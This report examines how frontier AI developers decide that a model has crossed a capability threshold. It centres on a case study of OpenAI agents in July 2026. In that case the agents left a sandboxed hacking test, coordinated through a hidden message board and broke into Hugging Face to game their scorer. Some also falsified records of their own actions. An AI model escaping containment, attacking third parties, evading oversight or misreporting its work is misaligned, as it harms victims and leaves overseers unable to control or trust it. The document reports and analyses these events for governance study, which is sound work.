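# Who decides that an AI model has crossed a capability threshold after an unexpected incident

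## Capability thresholds, drug safety signals and the question of who decides

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which the developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. One example is the ability to help a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. The companies that build the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new models against a short list of these thresholds and use the results to assign each model a risk tier. OpenAI has two tiers that carry obligations, High and Critical. Google has Critical Capability Levels, with a few Tracked Capability Levels for lesser dangers. Anthropic introduced the term AI Safety Levels in 2023 for both classes of models and the safeguards they needed, but since October 2024 it has used the term only for the safeguards.

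A company's safety framework is the document that sets out its thresholds, its safeguards and who decides. A determination is a recorded decision that a named model has or has not crossed a named threshold. Most determinations rest on tests that the company runs before release, which can miss capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. When an incident later suggests that a model can do more than its determination implies, someone has to choose whether to carry out a reassessment, which is a review of that determination. A trigger is an event, rule or outside request that makes a reassessment mandatory.

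Companies rate their own models partly because they wrote the rules before legislatures did. The research organisation METR first proposed policies of this kind, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*; Anthropic adopted one in September 2023 and Google followed in May 2024. California and the European Union have since made parts of these policies compulsory, but OpenAI still writes its own tiers and places its own models in them. Companies also rate their own models because they have the models, training records and logs before anyone outside sees them, and because the methods for rating a model remain unsettled. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that the company's assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues, however, that third parties should ideally decide which developers have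 to make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether the case is good enough.

Self-rating creates a conflict of interest because a higher rating burdens the company that issues it. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that tightening the controls on its research in the summer of 2026 had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

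### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds for cybersecurity

OpenAI tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its rating system covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent".

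A model is rated High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might do so by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". OpenAI must then protect the model from theft during development. It must also have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing the model, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company.

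A model can meet the Critical definition in either of two ways. It qualifies if, with tools attached but no human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" against many critical systems that are in real use and "hardened", or well defended. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. A model also qualifies if it "can devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person supplies "only a high level desired goal". In either case, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has worked out what safeguards and security controls a Critical model would need.

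The definition does not quantify its key terms. OpenAI does not fix how many systems are "many", or how well defended a "hardened" one must be, so two honest assessors could read the same incident differently. The halt also lasts only until OpenAI itself writes the missing standard. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026, when a model called Astra was already suspected of having reached that level, OpenAI still described the update as future work. It first applied the Critical rating on 1 September 2026, to Astra, in *Path to Astra* (2026). The opening lines of that announcement explain the rating in plain words that match the zero-day part of the definition but omit the part about novel strategies.

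### Who decides inside each company

At OpenAI, staff compile the test results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments. The group can determine whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research. It then recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms, and may decide without them. OpenAI says explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can demand reports and review decisions, and the board may reverse a decision where necessary. The board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, has its own oversight role for European purposes.

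There is a dispute over who does the groundwork for these decisions. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

Anthropic's decisions take the form of a Risk Report, a published assessment of the dangers of its models. In-house experts draft it and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on what follows for development and release. They send the result to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects part of the board. Normally both bodies learn of the decision after it is made. Their approval is required only when the case for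 going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to a danger that other companies' models already pose.

Crossing a threshold also has weaker consequences at Anthropic than the general definition suggests. Since version 3.0 of its policy (February 2026), the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it declines to commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer pauses alone, developers with weaker protections may set the pace. The policy's table lists four thresholds, none of which covers cyberattacks: known chemical or biological weapons, novel ones, AI systems in sensitive positions that could commit sabotage, and automated research.

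Google's staff assess a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, and if the model has reached one of the levels, "the appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google's one paragraph on its governance structure mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and escalation procedures, but it names no person or committee, so an outsider cannot tell who would respond to a doubt about a rating. Google deems the risk of further development and release acceptable for a model below every level, so if the rating is too low, the model also skips the later checks.

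### What the companies must do when new evidence arrives

None of these frameworks contains a firm rule that an incident reopens a determination. OpenAI applies the Preparedness Framework to new or updated deployments and to significant changes in how people can use an existing model, so an incident involving an unchanged model is not obviously covered. OpenAI does promise to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are failing, but that promise does not extend to the capability rating. The company can also ask the Safety Advisory Group for a "fast track" when a severe risk develops quickly, for instance because its understanding of a model's safety has changed. The fast track is optional and has no deadline. The duty to publish applies to major deployments, so OpenAI could complete a reassessment between releases without telling the public.

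The Frontier Governance Framework goes further. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May 2026 to explain how the company meets Californian and European law, and described the older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The newer document sets a lower threshold for harm, covering risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Its top cyber tier repeats the older framework's definition of Critical almost word for word. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI undertakes to carry out a new risk assessment and then update its Model Report, the file that documents the assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as a serious incident, has "materially undermined" the case for accepting the model's risks.

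This is the closest the three companies' frameworks come to an incident trigger, but it is weak, because OpenAI itself judges whether the grounds are reasonable and updates the report "as appropriate". The only fixed schedule is a check every six months on whether the report for its most capable models needs an update. OpenAI can decide that it doesn't if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. In principle, incidents inform risk assessment, since OpenAI lists investigations of serious incidents among its sources of evidence. But the published outline of its incident response plan, which runs from detection through containment and root causes to legal reporting, has no step that sends a case to the Safety Advisory Group for a new determination.

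In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents and began to introduce a new process for reporting such issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). A better reporting channel helps staff notice problems sooner, but it doesn't itself require anyone to revisit a rating. Later that month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company was working on a framework to codify the practice.

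Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each one must discuss whether the company believes it has crossed the thresholds in its table. Every publicly released model is therefore reassessed at least twice a year, whether or not there has been an incident, and the public can read the result, with redactions that Anthropic must acknowledge. No other commitment in the three companies' frameworks is as regular or as open. However, an incident does not bring the next report forward. Anthropic must publish between reports when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed in public. The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, however long it takes to do so. A Risk Report may also describe the position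 as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so Anthropic might not have to report on an incident just after that date for about seven months.

Google writes that it may revise its risk assessments and safeguards based on monitoring after release, including information about incidents, but it does not commit to doing so or set a deadline. Later versions of a model need a full new assessment only if their abilities have materially increased in a way that could undermine the earlier judgement. Google promises periodic assessments of misalignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions) once a model can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out a serious loss of control. It aims to inform government authorities if a model at a Critical Capability Level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but it does not commit to publishing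 a reassessment.

A company in doubt about a rating can also change the threshold. Anthropic revised its test for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, when it said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Google sets alert thresholds somewhat below each Critical Capability Level to give early warning. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company may move that threshold if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the Critical Capability Level. There are good reasons for such revisions, since a poorly defined threshold is misleading, and Anthropic records its changes in a public log. But the Anthropic executives who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold also propose changes to it, subject to board approval.

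### Capability, propensity and harm

Capability is what a model can do, propensity is what it tends to do, and harm is the damage that actually occurred. In its framework, Google measures capabilities against thresholds, and considers a model's propensities and the record of past events when judging how strong the safeguards must be. An incident combines all three. Suppose a company gives a model a hacking exercise inside a sealed test network, and the model finds an unknown flaw in the network's software, reaches the internet and copies the answers from another firm's server. The model has shown that it can find and use such a flaw, at least once and against that defence, and that it will sometimes cross a boundary without being told to. The other firm has suffered a break-in. The intrusion of July 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models,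 raised all three issues.

A single success shows that a model has an ability, even if it failed every earlier test. Whether that ability reaches a threshold depends on how well defended the target was and how much help the model had. One event is much weaker evidence of propensity, because propensity is a rate, and investigators would need to know how often the model had a similar opportunity and didn't take it. Harm is the poorest guide to the rating because it depends on luck and the victim's defences. A model could display a Critical ability in an incident that does almost no harm, and a very harmful incident might involve only abilities that the company had already rated correctly.

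After an incident, a company may say, perhaps correctly, that the damage was small or that it has since trained the model out of the behaviour. These points matter for deciding what safeguards to apply, but not for deciding whether the model had crossed a capability threshold.

Evidence from one incident often won't settle right away whether a model has crossed a threshold, but a company can act in the meantime. It can give the model a precautionary rating, which places it in the higher tier because nobody can rule out a crossing. OpenAI reports having done this "even in the absence of direct evidence" that a model had reached the new threshold. A company can also adopt an interim measure, such as a pause in training, until the determination is made. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards as soon as a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before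 any formal determination.

### The comparison with drug safety

Drug safety has dealt with a related problem for decades, but it divides the work differently. The manufacturer holds much of the evidence because it runs most of the trials and receives many of the later reports of side effects. An outside regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration, decides whether the drug may stay on sale and on what terms. Both look for safety signals, meaning information that suggests a new or changed link between a drug and a harm and is strong enough to need checking. If checking supports the link, a common result is relabelling, a change to the official prescribing information that may include a boxed warning, the most prominent kind in the United States. Occasionally the drug leaves the market. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because drug regulators can often count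 harms across large numbers of patients, whereas a capability threshold may concern damage that nobody has yet suffered.

In both fields, control over a rating consists of four powers: to reopen a settled determination, to obtain the evidence, to make the determination and to impose the consequence. Obtaining the evidence means getting access to logs, test results and the model itself or, for a drug, to the trial data. The determination is a ruling that a model has crossed a threshold or that a drug carries a risk, and the consequence may be a safeguard, a halt, a new label or a withdrawal. Under the companies' own frameworks, the company holds all four powers, except that Anthropic must seek an outside review in defined cases, and even then its executives make the determination. Different bodies can also hold different powers. For example, an agency that can demand a company's logs but cannot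 change the rating must still persuade the company to act on the evidence.

Delay has three intervals, which tend to have different causes. The first runs from the earliest result or event that pointed to the problem until someone responsible for the rating treats it as a reason for doubt. A long wait here suggests weak monitoring, or staff whose warnings were not acted on. The second runs from that recognition to the determination, while people gather evidence and argue over it. The third runs from determination to action, while people build safeguards, negotiate a label or remove a product from the market. Interim measures make delay harder to measure, since a company that pauses training on the day it recognises a problem protects people from that day, even if the determination takes months. Hindsight also makes it harder, because a first sign that looks unmistakable afterwards may have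 been one ambiguous result among hundreds when it arrived.

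## OpenAI's models and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped onto the internet during a closed test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month and which had a published cybersecurity rating of High. The other, an internal research model, did most of the work and had no published rating. The incident therefore raised the separate questions of whether GPT-5.6 Sol still belonged in the High tier and which tier the research model belonged in.

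### Warnings between May and July

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, which reconstructed the incident. The company trains and tests its agents (copies of a model that work on tasks with software tools) in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many tasks allowed no internet access, but the agents could download approved software packages from a shared internal service. On 8 May an agent that could not reach files it needed for its task tried and failed to get to the internet through that service. On 12 May another agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, and agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart came to use the service as a message board. By 26 May agents were using a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around the same time an internal team noticed an agent using the message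 board and saw instances of forbidden internet access.

The next warnings came during ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. On 26 June agents taking the test found a new flaw in the package service and gave themselves administrator rights over it. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into the wider network, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents continued for another week, until their traffic brought the service down late on 4 July.

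On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident, and responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. The responders shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. On 6 July the company reported the flaw to JFrog, the software's developer, and on 7 July it restarted its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board. Responders had identified the board eight days before that incident.

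Staff treated both events as network holes to close. But by 6 July OpenAI also knew that its agents could find and use a flaw unknown to the software's maker. That is evidence about capability, and OpenAI does not describe anyone passing it to the people responsible for risk tiers. Staff may have reacted this way partly because they were used to such incidents. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an unnamed OpenAI employee who said that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company, and that its system for evaluating models had no monitoring by default.

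### The intrusion and its discovery

On 8 July agents got back onto the internet through the rebuilt service and set up a new message board. Two days later one of them found working Hugging Face login credentials that somebody had left publicly exposed, and shared them with the rest. On 11 July agents combined stolen access with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems and began running commands on its production servers. In under 13 hours they went from one server to administrator-level control across several clusters, or groups of linked machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers, collected credentials for other internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion and stopped it, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement.

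Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, describing "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Booth reports that Hugging Face had also gone to the police about the attack before it knew whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data.

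Meanwhile the agents had gone back to attacking OpenAI's research network. On 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its clusters, and on the same day an alert led staff to begin shutting down the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored online. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials in response to a break-in on its own systems. The two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same event, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI probably could not have made the connection so quickly without Hugging Face's own investigation.

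By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model and of the models derived from it. On 28 July it updated its first statement to promise that, after completing its investigation, it would review the matter with the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework. It did not say whether the review would cover the models' ratings.

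### What METR and Redwood Research examined

On 29 July, OpenAI also reached an agreement with METR and Redwood Research, a research group that works on controlling AI systems, for an outside inquiry into the agents' behaviour. OpenAI asked for the inquiry, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The inquiry's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

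METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. METR says that, apart from cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It says this worry affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

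OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July. Almost every transcript the investigators read dated from 7 July or later, so in practice they studied a single week. The inquiry did not cover the signs in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, the effectiveness of safeguards or the company's handling of its investigation.

For that week, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had received test problems that, by mistake, had no solution. They soon worked out how to produce the expected answers anyway, but wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had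 obtained them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool the scoring system. Agents divided up the work, took assignments from coordinators and sometimes sacrificed their own task to gather information for the others. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions, though as far as METR could see, this happened only in small trials.

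The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. They also had too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse most of it. METR found several errors in that analysis, expects that there are others it missed, and cannot rule out that the model misled the investigators. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one reader called this method unacceptable for any case in which models really were scheming together. Another replied that OpenAI had at least let the investigators return twice for more data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to have much wider access after such incidents, including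 the ability to run the models and analyse their training data.

The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the test had encouraged the misbehaviour. None was about whether either model had crossed a capability threshold. The inquiry followed a template METR had written for studying propensity, and it left the rating to OpenAI.

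### GPT-5.6 Sol's rating before the incident

A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July, one day after the agents regained internet access and two days before they began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. The card rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity and explained why OpenAI had ruled out Critical.

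In the main test for Critical, OpenAI had the model hunt for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers, for days at a time with a large computing budget. The model found promising flaws and got partway to exploiting some of them, but it produced no working exploit of critical severity against software in its standard configuration. Irregular, an AI security company, gave the model 197 problems involving current software and hardware. The model solved 19, some of them by finding serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, but none of the nine hardest. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a simulated attack on a corporate network, which the model completed in seven of ten attempts. The institute judged the model capable of attacking at least small organisations with weak defences, once it had access to their networks.

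This was reasonable evidence for a rating below Critical, and the incident does not clearly overturn that rating, because GPT-5.6 Sol played a small part. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server by repeating an attack that another agent had already worked out, but the server's permissions stopped it from going much further. Other GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied small amounts of private data.

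OpenAI had listed ExploitGym among the tests with no threshold, so no score on it would by itself have moved a model into another tier. OpenAI learned more about the agents' abilities from what they did around the test than it could have from the score.

The research model is harder to assess. On 21 July OpenAI described it as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol. In August it said the two were comparable in scale and that it had trained the research model for persistence and collaboration between agents. OpenAI never intended to release the model, so outsiders had no system card to check the incident against.

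### Applying the Critical definition to the research model

Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, people outside the company were arguing that the research model had already reached the Critical threshold. Nolan (2026) collected their views in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it looked "awfully like" the model had met the criteria and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought "a plain reading" of the definition led to the same conclusion, because the model had worked on its own over a weekend and chained several zero-day exploits. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific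 questions about the rating. All three spoke a month before the technical report, when nobody outside OpenAI knew how many agents had taken part.

The definition's zero-day clause requires working exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention. The agents met part of this requirement by finding and using several unknown flaws without human help. Johnston himself doubted that they met the severity condition, and suggested that a model might have to show the most severe kind of exploit, such as one that gives an attacker control of the core of a computer's operating system. The agents gained that kind of control over one of OpenAI's machines on 19 July, but they did it by adapting a published exploit for a publicly known flaw, which was therefore not a zero-day. However, the agents also found a flaw at Hugging Face that let an outsider run commands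 on production servers, and security teams usually rank such flaws near the top of the severity scale.

The word "many" is a bigger obstacle to a Critical rating. The unknown flaws that OpenAI describes were mostly in two places, its own package service and Hugging Face's platform, and it is doubtful whether either counts as a "critical system", a term the definition doesn't explain. The incident doesn't show whether the model could exploit unknown flaws more widely, because the agents attacked only what seemed useful for passing their test, so the case for Critical is incomplete on this clause.

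The strategy clause fits the incident better. It requires a model to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The agents chose the target, planned the route and carried out the attack, getting from a closed sandbox to another company's private code. They had even less direction than the clause allows, because their instructions concerned a test problem and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

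Most of the individual steps in the strategy were not new. Exposed passwords, unknown flaws and movement from one machine to the next are common in break-ins, and OpenAI itself writes in its report that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". But hundreds of agents sharing discoveries across separate test runs was new, and in the same report OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of an automated group of agents mounting an unauthorised attack.

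It is still unclear whether the targets were hardened. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure", and that OpenAI's was never truly sealed because it connected to the package service. The agents also started their attack on Hugging Face with credentials that anyone could have found. But OpenAI concluded in its technical report that such agents can successfully attack "hardened production environments". Seven weeks earlier, in the system card, it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical partly because the model could not carry out "autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". OpenAI may have used "hardened" more loosely in the technical report. If it meant the same thing in both documents, it has described the research model doing what it said a model below Critical could not do.

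### Safeguards, computing budgets and pooled work

OpenAI has not publicly argued that the research model fell short of Critical, but its reports contain material for such an argument. The company had left its usual safeguards off during the test. It later found that models' tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. This finding concerns propensity, whereas OpenAI had left the safeguards off to measure the most its models could do. The Alignment Forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* makes a different complaint about the missing safeguards, that OpenAI had vouched for a set of safeguards on 20 July and a day later described an evaluation in which it had not used them.

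The computing budget deserves more weight. Some agents could reason at far greater length than OpenAI's products allow, and those that did were the most likely to join the message board. Most attackers couldn't afford an ability that appears only with that much computing. However, the definition sets no limit on cost, and OpenAI had itself used large computing budgets in the tests it relied on to rule out a Critical rating for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can't easily dismiss a success because it required a large budget.

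The best argument for doubt is that the threshold describes what "a model" can do, whereas some 1,200 agents pooled their work. OpenAI writes that this amplified their abilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". METR also thinks the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time. Yet most of the milestones on its list concern the agents' attempts to fool the scoring system. Individual agents took the decisive steps into Hugging Face. One found the credentials and, the next morning, the first way to extract private data. Another was the first to run commands on the servers. Both used shared tools and information, and it is unclear how far either would have got without them.

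It is also unclear why the agents' combined work should not count. Almost all of them were copies of one model, which OpenAI had trained to collaborate, and anyone with that model and enough computers could also run many copies. Giving a single agent a comparable target and the same budget could narrow the dispute, but only OpenAI could run that experiment, and by late July the company had closed off access to the model.

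On the public evidence, the research model plausibly met the strategy clause, but nobody has shown that it met the zero-day clause. Meeting either clause is enough for a Critical rating. This evidence would not justify a confident finding that the model was Critical, but it seems enough for a precautionary rating. OpenAI took that approach with its next model, Astra. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of ability.

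### No published determination

OpenAI appears never to have published a determination for the research model. In the last paragraph before the technical report's table of dates, OpenAI writes that its investigation and remedies have been subject to review through its usual safety governance, and describes the roles of the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee. Neither the report nor the summary OpenAI published the same day discloses what the two bodies concluded or mentions a tier for the research model.

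OpenAI did not re-rate GPT-5.6 Sol either. On 7 August it wrote that "previous models", including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been assessed as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update*, a system card for a revised version released after the incident, again treats the model as High. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for security professionals. The phrase "previous models" could include the research model, but OpenAI did not name it and gave no test results or reasons that would apply to it.

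Two later statements give a better indication of whether the research model had reached the Critical level. On 1 September OpenAI called Astra the "first model we are designating at this level", so an earlier model could have reached Critical without being designated. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the company's "first model to reach the Critical level". If OpenAI chose those words carefully, they imply that the research model had not reached it. But this implication is a poor substitute for a determination, because the product announcement gave no evidence for it that anyone could check.

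OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, so the model's internal status does not explain OpenAI's silence about a rating. OpenAI may have rated the model privately, as its publication rules allow. It might also reply that a rating no longer mattered once it had shut the model down. This is largely true for that model's future, since a Critical rating could hardly have required more than a complete stop.

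A determination would still have settled whether OpenAI had spent part of the summer developing a Critical model without the safeguards its own framework requires. It might also have affected related models. OpenAI says that Astra took no part in the intrusion, and it has consistently presented the incident and Astra's rating as separate. But it discloses in the technical report that another internal model, from the same family as Astra but with different later training, regained administrator access to OpenAI's package service on 19 July. That model used keys and code left by earlier agents, so the episode is weak evidence of the model's own ability. A written determination would nonetheless have had to address such a connection.

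A ruling would also have shown outsiders how OpenAI interprets "many", "hardened" and "all severity levels". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework by 18 August. Outsiders may never learn how OpenAI interprets the disputed wording, because a new text could replace it before anyone has applied it to this case.

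### The three intervals and the four powers

The first interval, from first sign to recognition, lasted 55 days if it ran from 26 May, around the time the internal team saw agents reach the internet, to 20 July. A later start is also defensible, because what staff saw in May showed mainly that agents would cross a boundary. Stronger evidence of capability came with the events behind the alert of 27 June and the security incident of 5 July, and counting from those dates gives 23 and 15 days. The end date is generous to OpenAI, because recognising on 20 July that its models had probably attacked Hugging Face did not amount to doubting their ratings. The first public sign that it might look at the incident under the Preparedness Framework came on 28 July, 63 days after 26 May.

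The second interval, from recognition to determination, has no known end. Forty-five days after 20 July, OpenAI called Astra its first Critical model but still had not published a rating for the research model. The third interval cannot be measured without a determination, but OpenAI did take interim measures. It began stopping the tests on 19 July and had shut down the research model by 25 July, five days after recognising its part in the attack. These quick, drastic measures removed most of the pressure to decide what rating the model should have had.

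OpenAI held all four powers over the rating. Only OpenAI could reopen the rating. Calvin, Johnston and Wildeford could ask questions in the press, but the company had no duty to answer them. OpenAI also controlled nearly all the evidence, though Hugging Face had its own server records and published its own account of the attack. METR saw only what OpenAI agreed to show it, on questions the two had agreed to cover.

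OpenAI's leadership was responsible for deciding whether the model had crossed a capability threshold, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. The preparedness team had been responsible for the framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and the disputed break-up of that team came in the same month as the incident. OpenAI alone decided to shut the model down. Hugging Face could expel the agents from its servers but had no say over the model behind them.

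Staff much lower in the company made the key decisions during the most important weeks. On 27 June on-call security staff let the test continue, and OpenAI mentions no involvement of the Safety Advisory Group at that point. The company has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a warning, who can pause a test and who may approve its restart. Responders to the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Those rules might well have stopped the agents in June. But the decisions that OpenAI lists for its new incident protocol, such as isolating systems and notifying victims, do not include reassessing the model's risk tier.

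## OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

On the night of 6 August 2026, sixteen days after announcing its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the Critical level of cybersecurity ability. It published this conclusion the next day. On 1 September it determined that the model had reached that level, and on 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

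Test results from the few days before 6 August, along with expert assessments, had prompted the doubt. If those results were the first sign, the interval from first sign to recognition lasted only days. Determination came 26 days after recognition. The last interval is hard to date, because OpenAI restricted work on Astra before it settled the rating, and on 1 September it announced both the rating and its belief that the safeguards were good enough.

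### The evidence for the rating

The evidence in OpenAI's 1 September announcement included Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. The score shows skill at writing exploits, but the zero-day clause of the Critical definition concerns undiscovered flaws. OpenAI also worried about contamination. If Astra's training data included descriptions of the flaws or finished exploits, the model could have remembered answers instead of working them out.

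OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 high-severity flaws that had become public more recently, which it labelled June–August 2026. All were in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded in running its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and produced much less text. Astra is less likely to have relied on memory in this test, provided that the flaws became public after OpenAI had collected its training data. But 20 flaws in one program are a narrow sample, and the model still started from flaws that other people had found. During the test, Astra also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in a chain of exploits, an unplanned result that bears more directly on the threshold.

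The published scores reflect the access that OpenAI gives vetted security professionals through a programme called Daybreak Blue, which is less restricted than what ordinary users get. That access is the right basis for a capability rating.

The expert-led assessments come closest to the definition's wording. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built a complete attack from them. When the browser opened a prepared file, the attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. In a hardened operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine. GPT-5.6 Sol had not produced an attack this severe in OpenAI's earlier tests.

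In the announcement, OpenAI did not identify the browser or the operating system, or disclose the number of attempts, the computing budget or how much the experts helped. The last omission matters most, because the definition requires a model to work "without human intervention". An expert who leads an assessment might only choose the target, or might also correct the model's mistakes.

OpenAI also did not explain how its evidence covers "many" critical systems. It described successes against a browser engine, a browser and an operating system, which could be only two products if the engine belonged to the browser. Perhaps the company had more evidence than it published. Or perhaps it treats success against a few widely used, heavily defended products as evidence about many others, which would be sensible, since a model that can break into those can presumably break into weaker ones. In that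 case, the small number of systems that the research model attacked in July is a weaker reason not to rate that model Critical. Anyone objecting to the rating would have to argue instead that Hugging Face's servers and OpenAI's own package service were easier targets.

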